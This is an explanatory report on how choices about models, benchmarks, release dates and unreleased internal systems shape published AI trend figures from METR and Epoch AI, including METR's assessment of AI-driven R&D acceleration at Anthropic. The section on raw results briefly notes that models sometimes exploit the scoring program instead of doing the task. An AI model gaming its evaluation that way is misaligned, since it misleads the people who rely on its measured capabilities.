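# Choices behind past AI trend data: how they shape the record and how to document them

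## What an observed AI trend is made of

Assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly state a recent trend as plain fact, such as "the time horizon of frontier models has doubled every few months", often just before a more contested passage about the future. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that performance in some areas "is doubling every eight months". According to the Irish Examiner article *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science of AI capabilities and risks, cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that AI systems can carry out doubles every seven months. Each of these claims is based on a trend series, which is a set of dated measurements of AI systems, together with any summary of it such as a growth rate or a doubling time.

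A sentence reporting an AI trend doesn't show the decisions behind it. Somebody decided which models count as "frontier", and whether to include models that companies use in-house but have not released. Somebody chose the tasks and found people to do them while being timed. Somebody also chose the required success rate, such as 50% or 80%, and the software through which the model works. A model may have seen the answers beforehand, tricked the scoring program, or solved nearly everything, and whoever compiles the data has to keep, correct or drop each such result. Somebody has to choose the first year and the shape of the fitted line. The date of the dataset also matters, since its owner may later revise the values for old models.

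### The basic terms

A model is a trained AI system, here mostly a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its release date is when the developer first makes it available to outsiders, and trend charts usually plot the model at that date. One name can cover several releases. For example, METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that tests AI models, lists two versions of GPT-4 with separate values.

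Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication, and large models take so many that people write the total as a power of ten. Training compute does not directly measure what the model can do. A frontier model is one of the most advanced models of its date, but the term has no single definition. People compiling data may choose frontier models by training compute or by test scores, and these methods produce different lists.

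To compare models, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks have two common problems. Contamination occurs when a model is exposed in training to a benchmark's questions or answers, which can inflate its score. Saturation occurs when the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. METR's task suite has this second problem at its upper end, and METR marks its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

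The last basic term is the harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and limits within which a model takes a test. METR calls the main part of it a scaffold. When METR moved its tests to a new software framework, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new frameworks. GPT-4o's result fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, according to the release note for Time Horizon 1.1, the current edition of METR's measurements (METR, 2026). The error margins overlap widely, so chance may account for much of these changes, but two of the five models scored significantly better in the old framework.

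### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Arguments about recent AI progress often rely on METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that METR predicts an AI agent will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. In the January 2026 edition, GPT-5's time horizon is 214 minutes, so METR predicts that it has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert about three and a half hours. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure does not cover office work in general.

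The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single score estimated statistically from many benchmarks. Epoch AI says the index currently uses 41, and a model scores higher if it does better on the harder ones. In *Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI explains that a score means nothing by itself. The scale has arbitrary anchors (Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150), and only the differences between models are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

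### Turning a doubling time into a yearly factor

Some writers give the speed of a trend as a doubling time and others as growth per year. The conversion is:

yearly factor = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

METR's doubling time for the full series since 2019 is 196.5 days. That is 1.86 doublings a year (365/196.5), so the time horizon grew about 3.6-fold a year (2^1.86). Rounding changes this result, because METR also describes the doubling time as "7 months", which is about 213 days and would give a factor of 3.3.

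The table applies the formula to the doubling times that METR published in January 2026 for its old edition (TH1) and its new one (TH1.1).

| Models included | TH1: doubling time | TH1: yearly factor | TH1.1: doubling time | TH1.1: yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 3.6 | 196.5 days | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 4.6 | 130.8 days | 6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 10.2 | 88.6 days | 17.4 |

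(In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so these are the values of one edition and not the latest word.)

Because the doubling time is in an exponent, a modest change in days can produce a large change in the yearly growth factor. METR described the new trend since 2023 as 20% more rapid than the old one. The doubling time shrank by about a fifth, but the yearly factor rose by half, from 4.6 to 6.9. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the same update, puts current growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling time of 110 days. That is between METR's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. Anyone comparing two published rates should convert both to the same unit and check that they cover the same years before concluding that the sources disagree.

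### Raw results, compiled series and summary figure

A published trend has three layers, and the bottom one is the raw results. METR runs each model six times on every task and records how each run went. It has also timed people on most of the tasks. Even the raw results involve judgement, because reviewers look at runs in which the model may have exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task, and they re-score some of them.

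The raw results are compiled into a series with one dated value, the time horizon, for each model. METR gets that value by fitting a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task, so a different curve would give a different series. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputes the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. In the recomputed results, difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and the series will climb quickly through the flat range.

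The summary figure, the doubling time, is the top layer. It is calculated from a line fitted to the compiled values, and it can change even when everything beneath it stays the same. Within either edition in the table, most of the difference between the rows comes from leaving out older models.

A trend's growth rate can also stay nearly the same when the underlying values change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This can happen because an error that lowers every value by the same percentage doesn't affect the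 doubling time.

All three layers changed in the new edition of METR's data. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model itself had not changed, while the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Lower values for older models and higher values for newer ones made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. The doubling time for the full period since 2019 hardly changed, but this is slightly weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because METR carried over the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which anchor the early end of the line.

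### Where projection begins

These layers all describe the past. A projection takes the summary figure and adds an assumption, at minimum that the rate will hold. The Irish Examiner's account of the International AI Safety Report gives the doubling every seven months in one sentence and begins the next with "if that rate of progress continues". The UK AI Security Institute explicitly separates its trend from a forecast, calling its own fitted curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The warning was apt, as the Institute's estimated doubling time for cybersecurity tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The later estimate counts from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and two newer models have since performed well above that trend.

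A note published by METR and written by one of its time-horizon paper's main authors shows how much the added assumption can matter. It discusses a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. One parameter in the model sets how far future growth departs from a steady exponential, and there is little data with which to set it. Changing that parameter moves the forecast date of the first fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050, so people who agree on all the past data can still differ by twenty years in their forecasts.

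### Common ground or common data

In one view of the record, the past is settled well enough to serve as common ground for people who disagree about the future. These people do often start from the same chart. Techno-optimists cite METR's chart as a sign that machines with broad human-level ability are close, and people worried about AI safety cite it as a sign of catastrophe, as The Indian Express described in *How do you measure an AI boom?*. A sceptic can start from it too. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus assumes for the sake of argument that METR made the graph carefully, then disputes the inferences drawn from it, arguing that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that software tasks are not general intelligence.

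The METR author's note makes the statistical case for this view. The author concedes that single values are imprecise, historically by a factor of about two in each direction, and doubts that it makes sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last. But because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, even sizeable errors in the human times have little effect on the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months. ErnestScribbler's recalculation also supports this view.

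On the other view, the trends agree partly because they draw on the same few datasets. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that other famous charts of an approaching take-off often rest on the same concept and data as METR's. According to Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the International AI Safety Report uses METR's chart as a key reference, and various experts build their own work on it. A reader who finds a doubling every seven months in a safety report, a forecast and a newspaper may therefore be seeing the same measurement three times.

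A fault in that measurement would pass to everyone who uses it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the faults are severe. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of METR's original 170, have public solutions, which models have very probably seen in training. Witkin also estimates that the human time for each task rests on only about three successful attempts, by people whom METR recruited mainly through its own professional network and paid by the hour. These figures describe the original suite, which METR has since enlarged and partly repaired. A constant bias in the human times would again leave the slope unchanged. Contamination is harder to dismiss, because it could change the slope if newer models have seen more of the public solutions than older ones did.

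The two views differ most clearly over the last few years of the record. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest have estimates. Those long tasks largely determine the values of the newest models. The METR author passes on a colleague's warning that a systematic error in them could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. ErnestScribbler likewise notes that the doubling time itself could change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could not be tested with the available data. The long-run slope therefore deserves much more trust than the recent speed-up, which most current arguments rely on.

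Leaving models out can change a trend as much as faulty tasks can, even when the arithmetic is correct. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) discusses METR's investigation of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. thezvi grants that, with public models alone, one could argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump at one model, Claude Mythos. With Anthropic's internal models added, that argument no longer holds, and the trend accelerates.

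People who compile or check a trend series work through the decisions in a fairly fixed order. They first decide what counts as a frontier model, which determines which models to look for, and then which of those models' releases to include in the dataset. Next they choose the benchmarks and tasks, then decide which scores are valid. When tests saturate, they must also decide how to join one scale to another. Only then can the compiler fit a trend line, recalculate the result under other reasonable choices, and document it for later readers.

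## Deciding which models count as frontier

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, shows how much a frontier list based on training compute can differ from one based on test scores. In September 2026 it still had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. But it scores 146.9 on the ECI, slightly less than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, so it never held the record. A rule that keeps only record scores therefore leaves out a model that a compute ranking would place among the most important of its year.

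### The rules in use

One common rule keeps the top few models by training compute at each date. The rule doesn't use test scores, so saturated or contaminated benchmarks can't distort the list, and the threshold rises automatically as models grow. But it can miss a leading model whose developer uses compute more efficiently. The number of models to keep is also a compromise. When Epoch AI compared Chinese models with all others, it kept the ten largest at each date because the single largest would have left too few points for reliable statistics. Outside China, compute has grown 4.8-fold a year since late 2021 among the top ten and 4.2-fold among the single largest models. In China, it has grown more slowly among the top ten than among the single largest, at 2.9-fold a year compared with 3.1-fold.

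To track how good the best available model was at each date, a compiler can instead keep only record-setting models, those that scored higher on release than every earlier model in the series. Epoch AI uses this rule for the ECI trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. Applying the rule still takes judgement. LLaMA-65B, which scored 109.7, came out 18 days before GPT-4, which scored 126.2, so the rule alone would count LLaMA-65B as an early record. The published trend starts at GPT-4 because Epoch's analysts judge it the first frontier model in the dataset. They also count records separately for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models. Five of the ten non-reasoning records came out after o1-mini, the first reasoning model in the series, and scored below the best reasoning model available at the time.

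Keeping only records also leaves few data points. In the September 2026 table, 23 of more than 200 models determine the two trend lines. A record is more likely than an ordinary score to be partly due to luck, because it is the highest of many uncertain measurements. A pause between records also doesn't show up in the series until the next record ends it. No model in the table set a record between Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and the middle of August, so the series has no data points for those two months, although Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both came within 1.5 points of the record.

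Informal charts often follow the main numbered releases of a few well-known developers. Readers recognise these models, and the compiler compares models of a similar kind. The measured trend depends on which developers are followed. In the same table, Anthropic's Claude Opus line gained 14.5 points a year from version 4 to version 4.8, while Google's Gemini Pro line gained 11.2 a year from version 2.5 to version 3.1, over a slightly different period. New developers are missing from the chart until somebody adds them. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company that a list drawn up in 2024 could easily have left out, scored 139.7 in January 2025, two points more than OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did a month later. Version numbers are also an unreliable guide, since GPT-5.5 Instant scores 15 points less than GPT-5.5.

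A threshold is easier to check than a ranking, because a model passes or fails regardless of other models. But a fixed threshold stops identifying the frontier as the field grows. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists models above 10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-3. Two models passed that mark in 2017. By October 2024, 127 had passed it and another 94 probably had. A threshold in dollars has the same weakness unless it rises with spending, and it needs training cost estimates, which exist for only 225 of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database.

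The last option is to let the staff decide which models count as frontier. They can include a model that matters but fails every formal test, but an outsider will find the list hard to reproduce. Most of the rules above also involve some discretion.

### Epoch AI's criteria and how they changed

Epoch's model database deserves a closer look because it combines nearly all of these rules and because so many compute charts start from it. A model enters the database if there is reliable documentation of it, if it learns from data, and if somebody actually trained it. Epoch AI then marks a model as notable if it meets any one of six criteria:

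- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical significance;
- comparable notability in the judgement of Epoch's staff.

Several of these criteria need further rules. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can waive the benchmark requirement, as they did for GraphCast, a weather model that its developers had compared with other systems on a weather database. The cost threshold depends on the most expensive model so far. Once that model has cost $300 million, the threshold is $3 million. When a developer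 releases several sizes of one model, staff favour the version that used the most compute.

Using citations as a criterion can change the record of past years, because citations accumulate. A model from 2024 may gain enough citations to count as notable in 2027, and a notable-models series downloaded then will contain a 2024 point that an earlier download lacked. Notability can also be uneven between countries. Epoch AI dropped the requirement for the comparison with China because Chinese models had been less likely to qualify.

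"Frontier" is a separate label in the same database, and its definition changed in 2026. The 18 September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute at release. The definition was the same on Epoch AI's data page of 28 July 2026. By 8 October, Epoch AI had changed the number to 5, and it was still 5 in late November. Anyone with an undated copy can use the stated size of the database to tell which definition applies. The number is 10 in texts that give "over 3500" models or fewer, and 5 in those that give "over 3600" or more.

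Epoch AI's changelog contains little about earlier definitions of the frontier label. Its entry for 2 May 2025 records only that the frontier criterion "was clarified", without the old or the new wording. A file from June 2026 and one from November can therefore both have a "Frontier model" column but use different tests for it. In the newer version, 138 models pass.

The citation threshold is inconsistent as well. The documentation gives 5,000, but in November 2026 Epoch AI's data page still gave 1,000. The lower figure is probably a leftover, because the *Epoch Database Guide*, whose last listed edit is from February 2024, contains almost the same sentence, with 1,000 citations and no cost criterion. The data page also has two definitions of a notable model, one with the cost criterion and one without. An assessment that describes its models as "notable according to Epoch AI" needs to specify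 the text and the date.

Moving from the top ten models to the top five probably changes the growth rate little. Epoch AI ran its analysis of what drives compute growth with the top 5, 10 and 15 models and found no statistically significant difference in the slope, though samples this small could hide a modest one. The share of growth explained by a larger number of chips changed somewhat more, from 40% in the top ten to 48% in the top five. A count of frontier models by country or company would presumably change far more, since the list is shorter.

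### Three accounts of compute growth

The way models are selected can shape a compute trend. In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, rising 300,000 times between AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. OpenAI had selected results that were relatively well known, gave enough information for an estimate, and "used a lot of compute for their time". The last condition makes the series a record of unusually large projects. OpenAI left *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, out of the trend and put it in an appendix on modest computing budgets. The paper's model took about 900 times less compute to train than the neural translation system that OpenAI did include.

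*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's trend. It concludes that two trends had run side by side since late 2015, one for ordinary models and one for very large models from big companies. The table compares its results with OpenAI's and with the November 2026 figure from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The yearly growth factors are calculated from the doubling times.

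| Published | Models | Period | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 well-known, compute-heavy results | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 |
| 2022 | 72 regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 |
| 2022 | 16 large-scale models | late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 |
| 2026 | Top 5 language models at each date | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5.0 |

Each row of the table describes a different group of models over a different period, so the sequence from top to bottom does not show a boom followed by a slowdown and a partial recovery.

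The 2022 team reran its own data to find out why its result differed from OpenAI's. Over OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, the team's 31 models gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. Using twice as many models as OpenAI had therefore changed the estimate by only 0.3 months. Extending the period to February 2022, with 93 models, lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. By this comparison, the added years account for about 2 of the 2.3 months between the two estimates, and the larger sample accounts for the rest.

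However, part of the apparent difference between the periods comes from which models are included in each. From the end of 2017 to 2022, compute across all models doubled every 4.5 months. Over the whole period it doubled every 5.7 months, which is slower than in either half (3.7 and 4.5 months). This is possible because the fitted line for the first half ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the line for the second half starts about twenty times lower, at about 5 × 10^19. The first half ends among the giant AlphaGo systems, while the second starts with a more ordinary mix of models.

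After 2017, the choice of models alone can change the estimated doubling time by a factor of two. Over the same four years, compute doubled every 4.2 months for regular-scale models (7.2-fold growth a year) and every 8.7 months for large-scale models (2.6-fold). But Sevilla and colleagues are not confident in the distinction between the two groups. They describe the sorting as "an intuitive decision" that they justified afterwards with a statistical threshold. They add that the apparently slower growth of the large-scale models may be noise, since there are only 16 of them.

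Much of the disagreement comes from the treatment of two systems, AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master. Compute growth looks steep in a series that ends with AlphaGo Zero, as OpenAI's headline comparison did, but almost flat in one that starts there. Lyzhov, whose 2021 analysis Sevilla and colleagues discuss, added seven later models to OpenAI's data and concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. In its comparison with China, Epoch AI leaves out both AlphaGo systems as outliers. This choice is defensible for a trend in language models, but it removes the end point of the best-known early compute trend.

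Later estimates are closer together. In May 2024 Epoch AI found that the compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the period since February 2022 alone, the estimate was 4.4-fold, but the interval of 1.5 to 11.8 was wide enough to include both a sharp slowdown and a doubling time of under four months. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2024) reports similar growth for frontier models, recent language models and models from leading companies. The current estimate is fivefold a year, with an interval of 4 to 6. Most reasonable selection rules now give long-run compute growth of about four- to fivefold a year.

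### When developers do not disclose compute

Ranking models by compute requires compute figures, which Epoch has for 38% of the models in its database. The gaps are worst among the models that matter most to the ranking, because leading companies now rarely publish the necessary details. If the ranking includes only models with known compute, its top five will favor developers that disclose more. Epoch AI noted that in 2024 this rule would have excluded Claude 3 and the video generator Sora. Missing data probably also explains Grok 4's position in September 2026, since dozens of later models score higher on the ECI and it would be surprising if none had used more compute.

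The alternative is to estimate the missing values. Epoch AI inferred the compute for Gemini 1.5 Pro from benchmark scores and labelled the result low-precision. The argument for GPT-4.1 was even looser. The model performed better than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI had more hardware by then, so its compute was probably above 10^25 FLOP. Such estimates keep important models in the series, but they make the rule depend partly on test scores, when its main advantage was avoiding them. They also make it circular to use the series as evidence that more compute leads to better scores.

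There is some evidence that the trend holds when estimates of this kind are included. Epoch AI added 11 of them, including estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the comparison with China, and the main results did not noticeably change. That dataset ended in January 2025, so the test does not cover later models.

Errors in individual compute values are a bigger problem for the list of frontier models than for the slope of the trend. Epoch AI considers its "confident" records accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. When compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, a factor of 10 about seventeen months and a factor of 30 just over two years. A model with a speculative value could therefore belong near the top of the ranking or well outside it. Such errors partly cancel out over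 a decade of data, but they can easily change which five models count as the frontier this year.

### Whether "Pro" variants count

Rules based on scores avoid the disclosure problem, but they still have borderline cases. OpenAI often releases a model together with a more expensive "Pro" variant. On 23 April 2026 it released GPT-5.5, which scores 158.67 on the ECI, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.71. Epoch AI counts the Pro variant as the record. This is appropriate for tracking the highest capability available at any price, but someone studying what most customers use might leave the variant out.

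The starting point is GPT-5, with 150.00 points on 7 August 2025, which is 259 days earlier. The yearly rate is the gain in points × 365 / days:

with Pro variants: 11.71 × 365 / 259 = 16.5 points a year

without Pro variants: 8.67 × 365 / 259 = 12.2 points a year

Two writers could thus use the same table correctly and disagree about whether the frontier was moving faster or slower than Epoch's trend of 14 points a year. The scores of GPT-5.5 and its Pro variant are also not clearly different, because their 90% intervals (156.4 to 161.5 and 159.0 to 164.9) overlap.

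Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with 162.48 points. It is the record under both rules, and both now give 12.48 × 365 / 306 = 14.9 points a year. A single model removed the whole disagreement in 47 days. The agreement offers little reassurance, though, because each rate is calculated only from its two end points, and the two rules now share both.

Fitting a line through all the records, as Epoch does, brings part of the difference back. The table below applies both rules to Epoch's scores of 1 September 2026. Without Pro variants, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro drop out, and the standard versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 replace their Pro versions. (Gemini 3 Pro stays, since "Pro" there is the name of Google's main model. A filter on the word alone would wrongly remove it.)

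| Window and method | Days | With Pro variants | Without Pro variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, end points | 259 | 16.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, end points | 306 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, fitted line | 306 | 16.7 | 14.2 |
| o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, fitted line | 635 | 14.2 | 13.2 |

The fitted lines differ by about 2.4 points a year over ten months and by 1 point a year over 21 months. The gap is smaller over a longer window because any disagreement about the last score is divided by more time. For example, GPT-5.5 and its Pro variant score 3 points apart, which changes a rate calculated from only the first and last scores by 4.3 points a year over 259 days. The window must exceed three years before that change falls below 1 point a year. Reasoning models don't have that long a record yet, since the first of them appeared in September 2024. Epoch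 AI elsewhere places that date five months after the index began to speed up.

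## Deciding which releases enter the dataset

A rule for picking frontier models can select only models that somebody has tested and dated. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 but did not add it to its time-horizon chart until May. Anyone who copied the chart in April got a dataset without that model, however carefully they then defined "frontier".

### How models go missing

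The most capable models may be missing from a dataset because their developers have not released them. Anthropic had three such models in 2026, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Other models are open only to selected customers, as Mythos Preview was at first. Outside testers need the developer's permission to test these models, and the compiler has to decide whether limited access counts as a release. Epoch AI lists each model's accessibility next to its date, which makes that decision easier to check.

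Old models can also drop out of the dataset. Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can't run it on a new benchmark, so its place in the series depends on saved results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* extended the ECI back to March 2022 by adding a GPT-3.5 score from an earlier study by the same analysts.

Cost is another obstacle. Six runs on each of METR's 228 tasks come to 1,368 runs per model, and some of those tasks would take a human expert more than a working day. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter model use. Some also give it access before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025 (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). Models from a developer that offers neither access nor tokens will probably enter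 the time-horizon series later or not at all.

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, so a model with only a few results is hard to place. Lags in the data can also mislead readers. Globaia, a website that redraws AI data from Epoch, METR and others, has benchmark results up to 10 November 2026 alongside time horizons that end on 7 April. A reader could mistake the seven-month gap in the time horizons for a pause in progress.

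Some scores come only from the developer, and the tested model isn't always the one customers get. Anthropic measured the offensive cyber abilities of Claude Haiku 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that in one of these tests, a pre-release version completed 3.3% of the challenges, compared with 67.6% for the larger Opus 5.5. The result may be sound, but a dataset that lists the model only as "Haiku 5.5" leaves out that it was a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

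### Which date to use

The end of training is the closest available date to when a capability emerged. This date suits questions about what a company could do in-house, but outsiders rarely know it. Developers also keep adjusting a model after the main training run, so there may be no single end. The date of evaluation shows when somebody first measured the capability, but it depends on when the tester got to the model. The release date is public and easy to check, which is why most charts use it. It becomes ambiguous when a company opens a model to a few customers first and to everyone else later.

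Mythos Preview could be dated to March, based on METR's evaluation, or to May, based on the chart update. Globaia's copy of the METR chart places the newest time horizon, about 17 hours, in April. (METR considers values this high unreliable.) At the 129-day doubling time shown on that chart, the trend line rises by almost 40% in two months. The same measurement could therefore look well ahead of the trend if dated to March but close to it if dated to May.

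Mixing two kinds of date changes the slope of a trend line, whereas dating every model two months later only moves the line. Suppose a company releases two models 12 months apart, and the second scores 24 points higher. If the compiler dates only the second model by the end of its training, two months before its release, the gain appears to take 10 months, and the rate rises from 24 to 28.8 points a year. This can easily happen when a compiler adds unreleased models, which have no release date, to a series of released ones.

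### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, contains a prominent series that includes unreleased models. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research. They had benchmark scores for internal models, as well as data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and staffing, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

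The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Over eight months of progress in two* explains in an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because AECI uses internal as well as external benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while Epoch's index depends more on mathematics at the high end.

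METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

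Different sets of models give different estimates:

| Models included | Later rate compared with earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, as in the Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's models, with newer unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's models and those of other developers | 1.4 times |

The 1.7 figure comes from thezvi, who attributes the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to the additional internal models. It is the closest figure to an estimate from released models only, though Anthropic may have calculated it somewhat differently. Globaia agrees that the newer unreleased models account for most of the gap. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval. METR also had data on a 2022 model that Anthropic never released. Adding a model that early in the series could change the earlier rate, and therefore the ratio.

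Including other developers makes a bigger difference than including unreleased models. According to Globaia, METR gives two interpretations of the drop to 1.4. If Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, part of its later speed was catching up, and 1.4 is more accurate than the higher figure. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. Under either interpretation, METR's result is much stronger evidence of a speedup at Anthropic than of one across the whole frontier.

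In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist makes a related criticism of the assessment. The break in Anthropic's trend also appears in Epoch's ordinary ECI, which includes no internal models. The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, whereas Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that large-scale reasoning training gave Anthropic the same one-time benefit a year later. METR itself lists an unusually low early growth rate at Anthropic among the reasons it may be overestimating the acceleration.

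METR attributes most of the current acceleration, at a rough guess 80%, to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR finds such self-reports hard to interpret. Chan and Huamani also note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the result may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier work.

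Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The published version lacks the detailed list of data that METR saw and, according to thezvi, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. It also lacks at least one rival explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) quotes a passage in which an Anthropic researcher's favoured interpretation appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor". The omission matters because METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI.

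According to METR, Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. An assessment can therefore cite 1.9 as METR's estimate, but not as a figure that others have reproduced.

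The result also affects how Anthropic applies its own safety rules. On 22 September, Anthropic stated in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Six weeks later METR published a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two positions are closer than they look, because if progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone speeds up progress by 1.7 or 1.8 times, which is still below two.

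### A single jump or a faster rate

A single jump at Mythos, which thezvi accepts as a possible reading of the public models (counting the restricted Mythos Preview as public), can look like an acceleration for a while. Suppose a developer gains 15 points a year and also makes one jump of 14 points. In the year of the jump it gains 29 points, so its rate looks as if it has nearly doubled. If it then returns to its old rate, its average over the two years falls to 22 points a year. Distinguishing a single jump from a lasting acceleration therefore requires data from later models.

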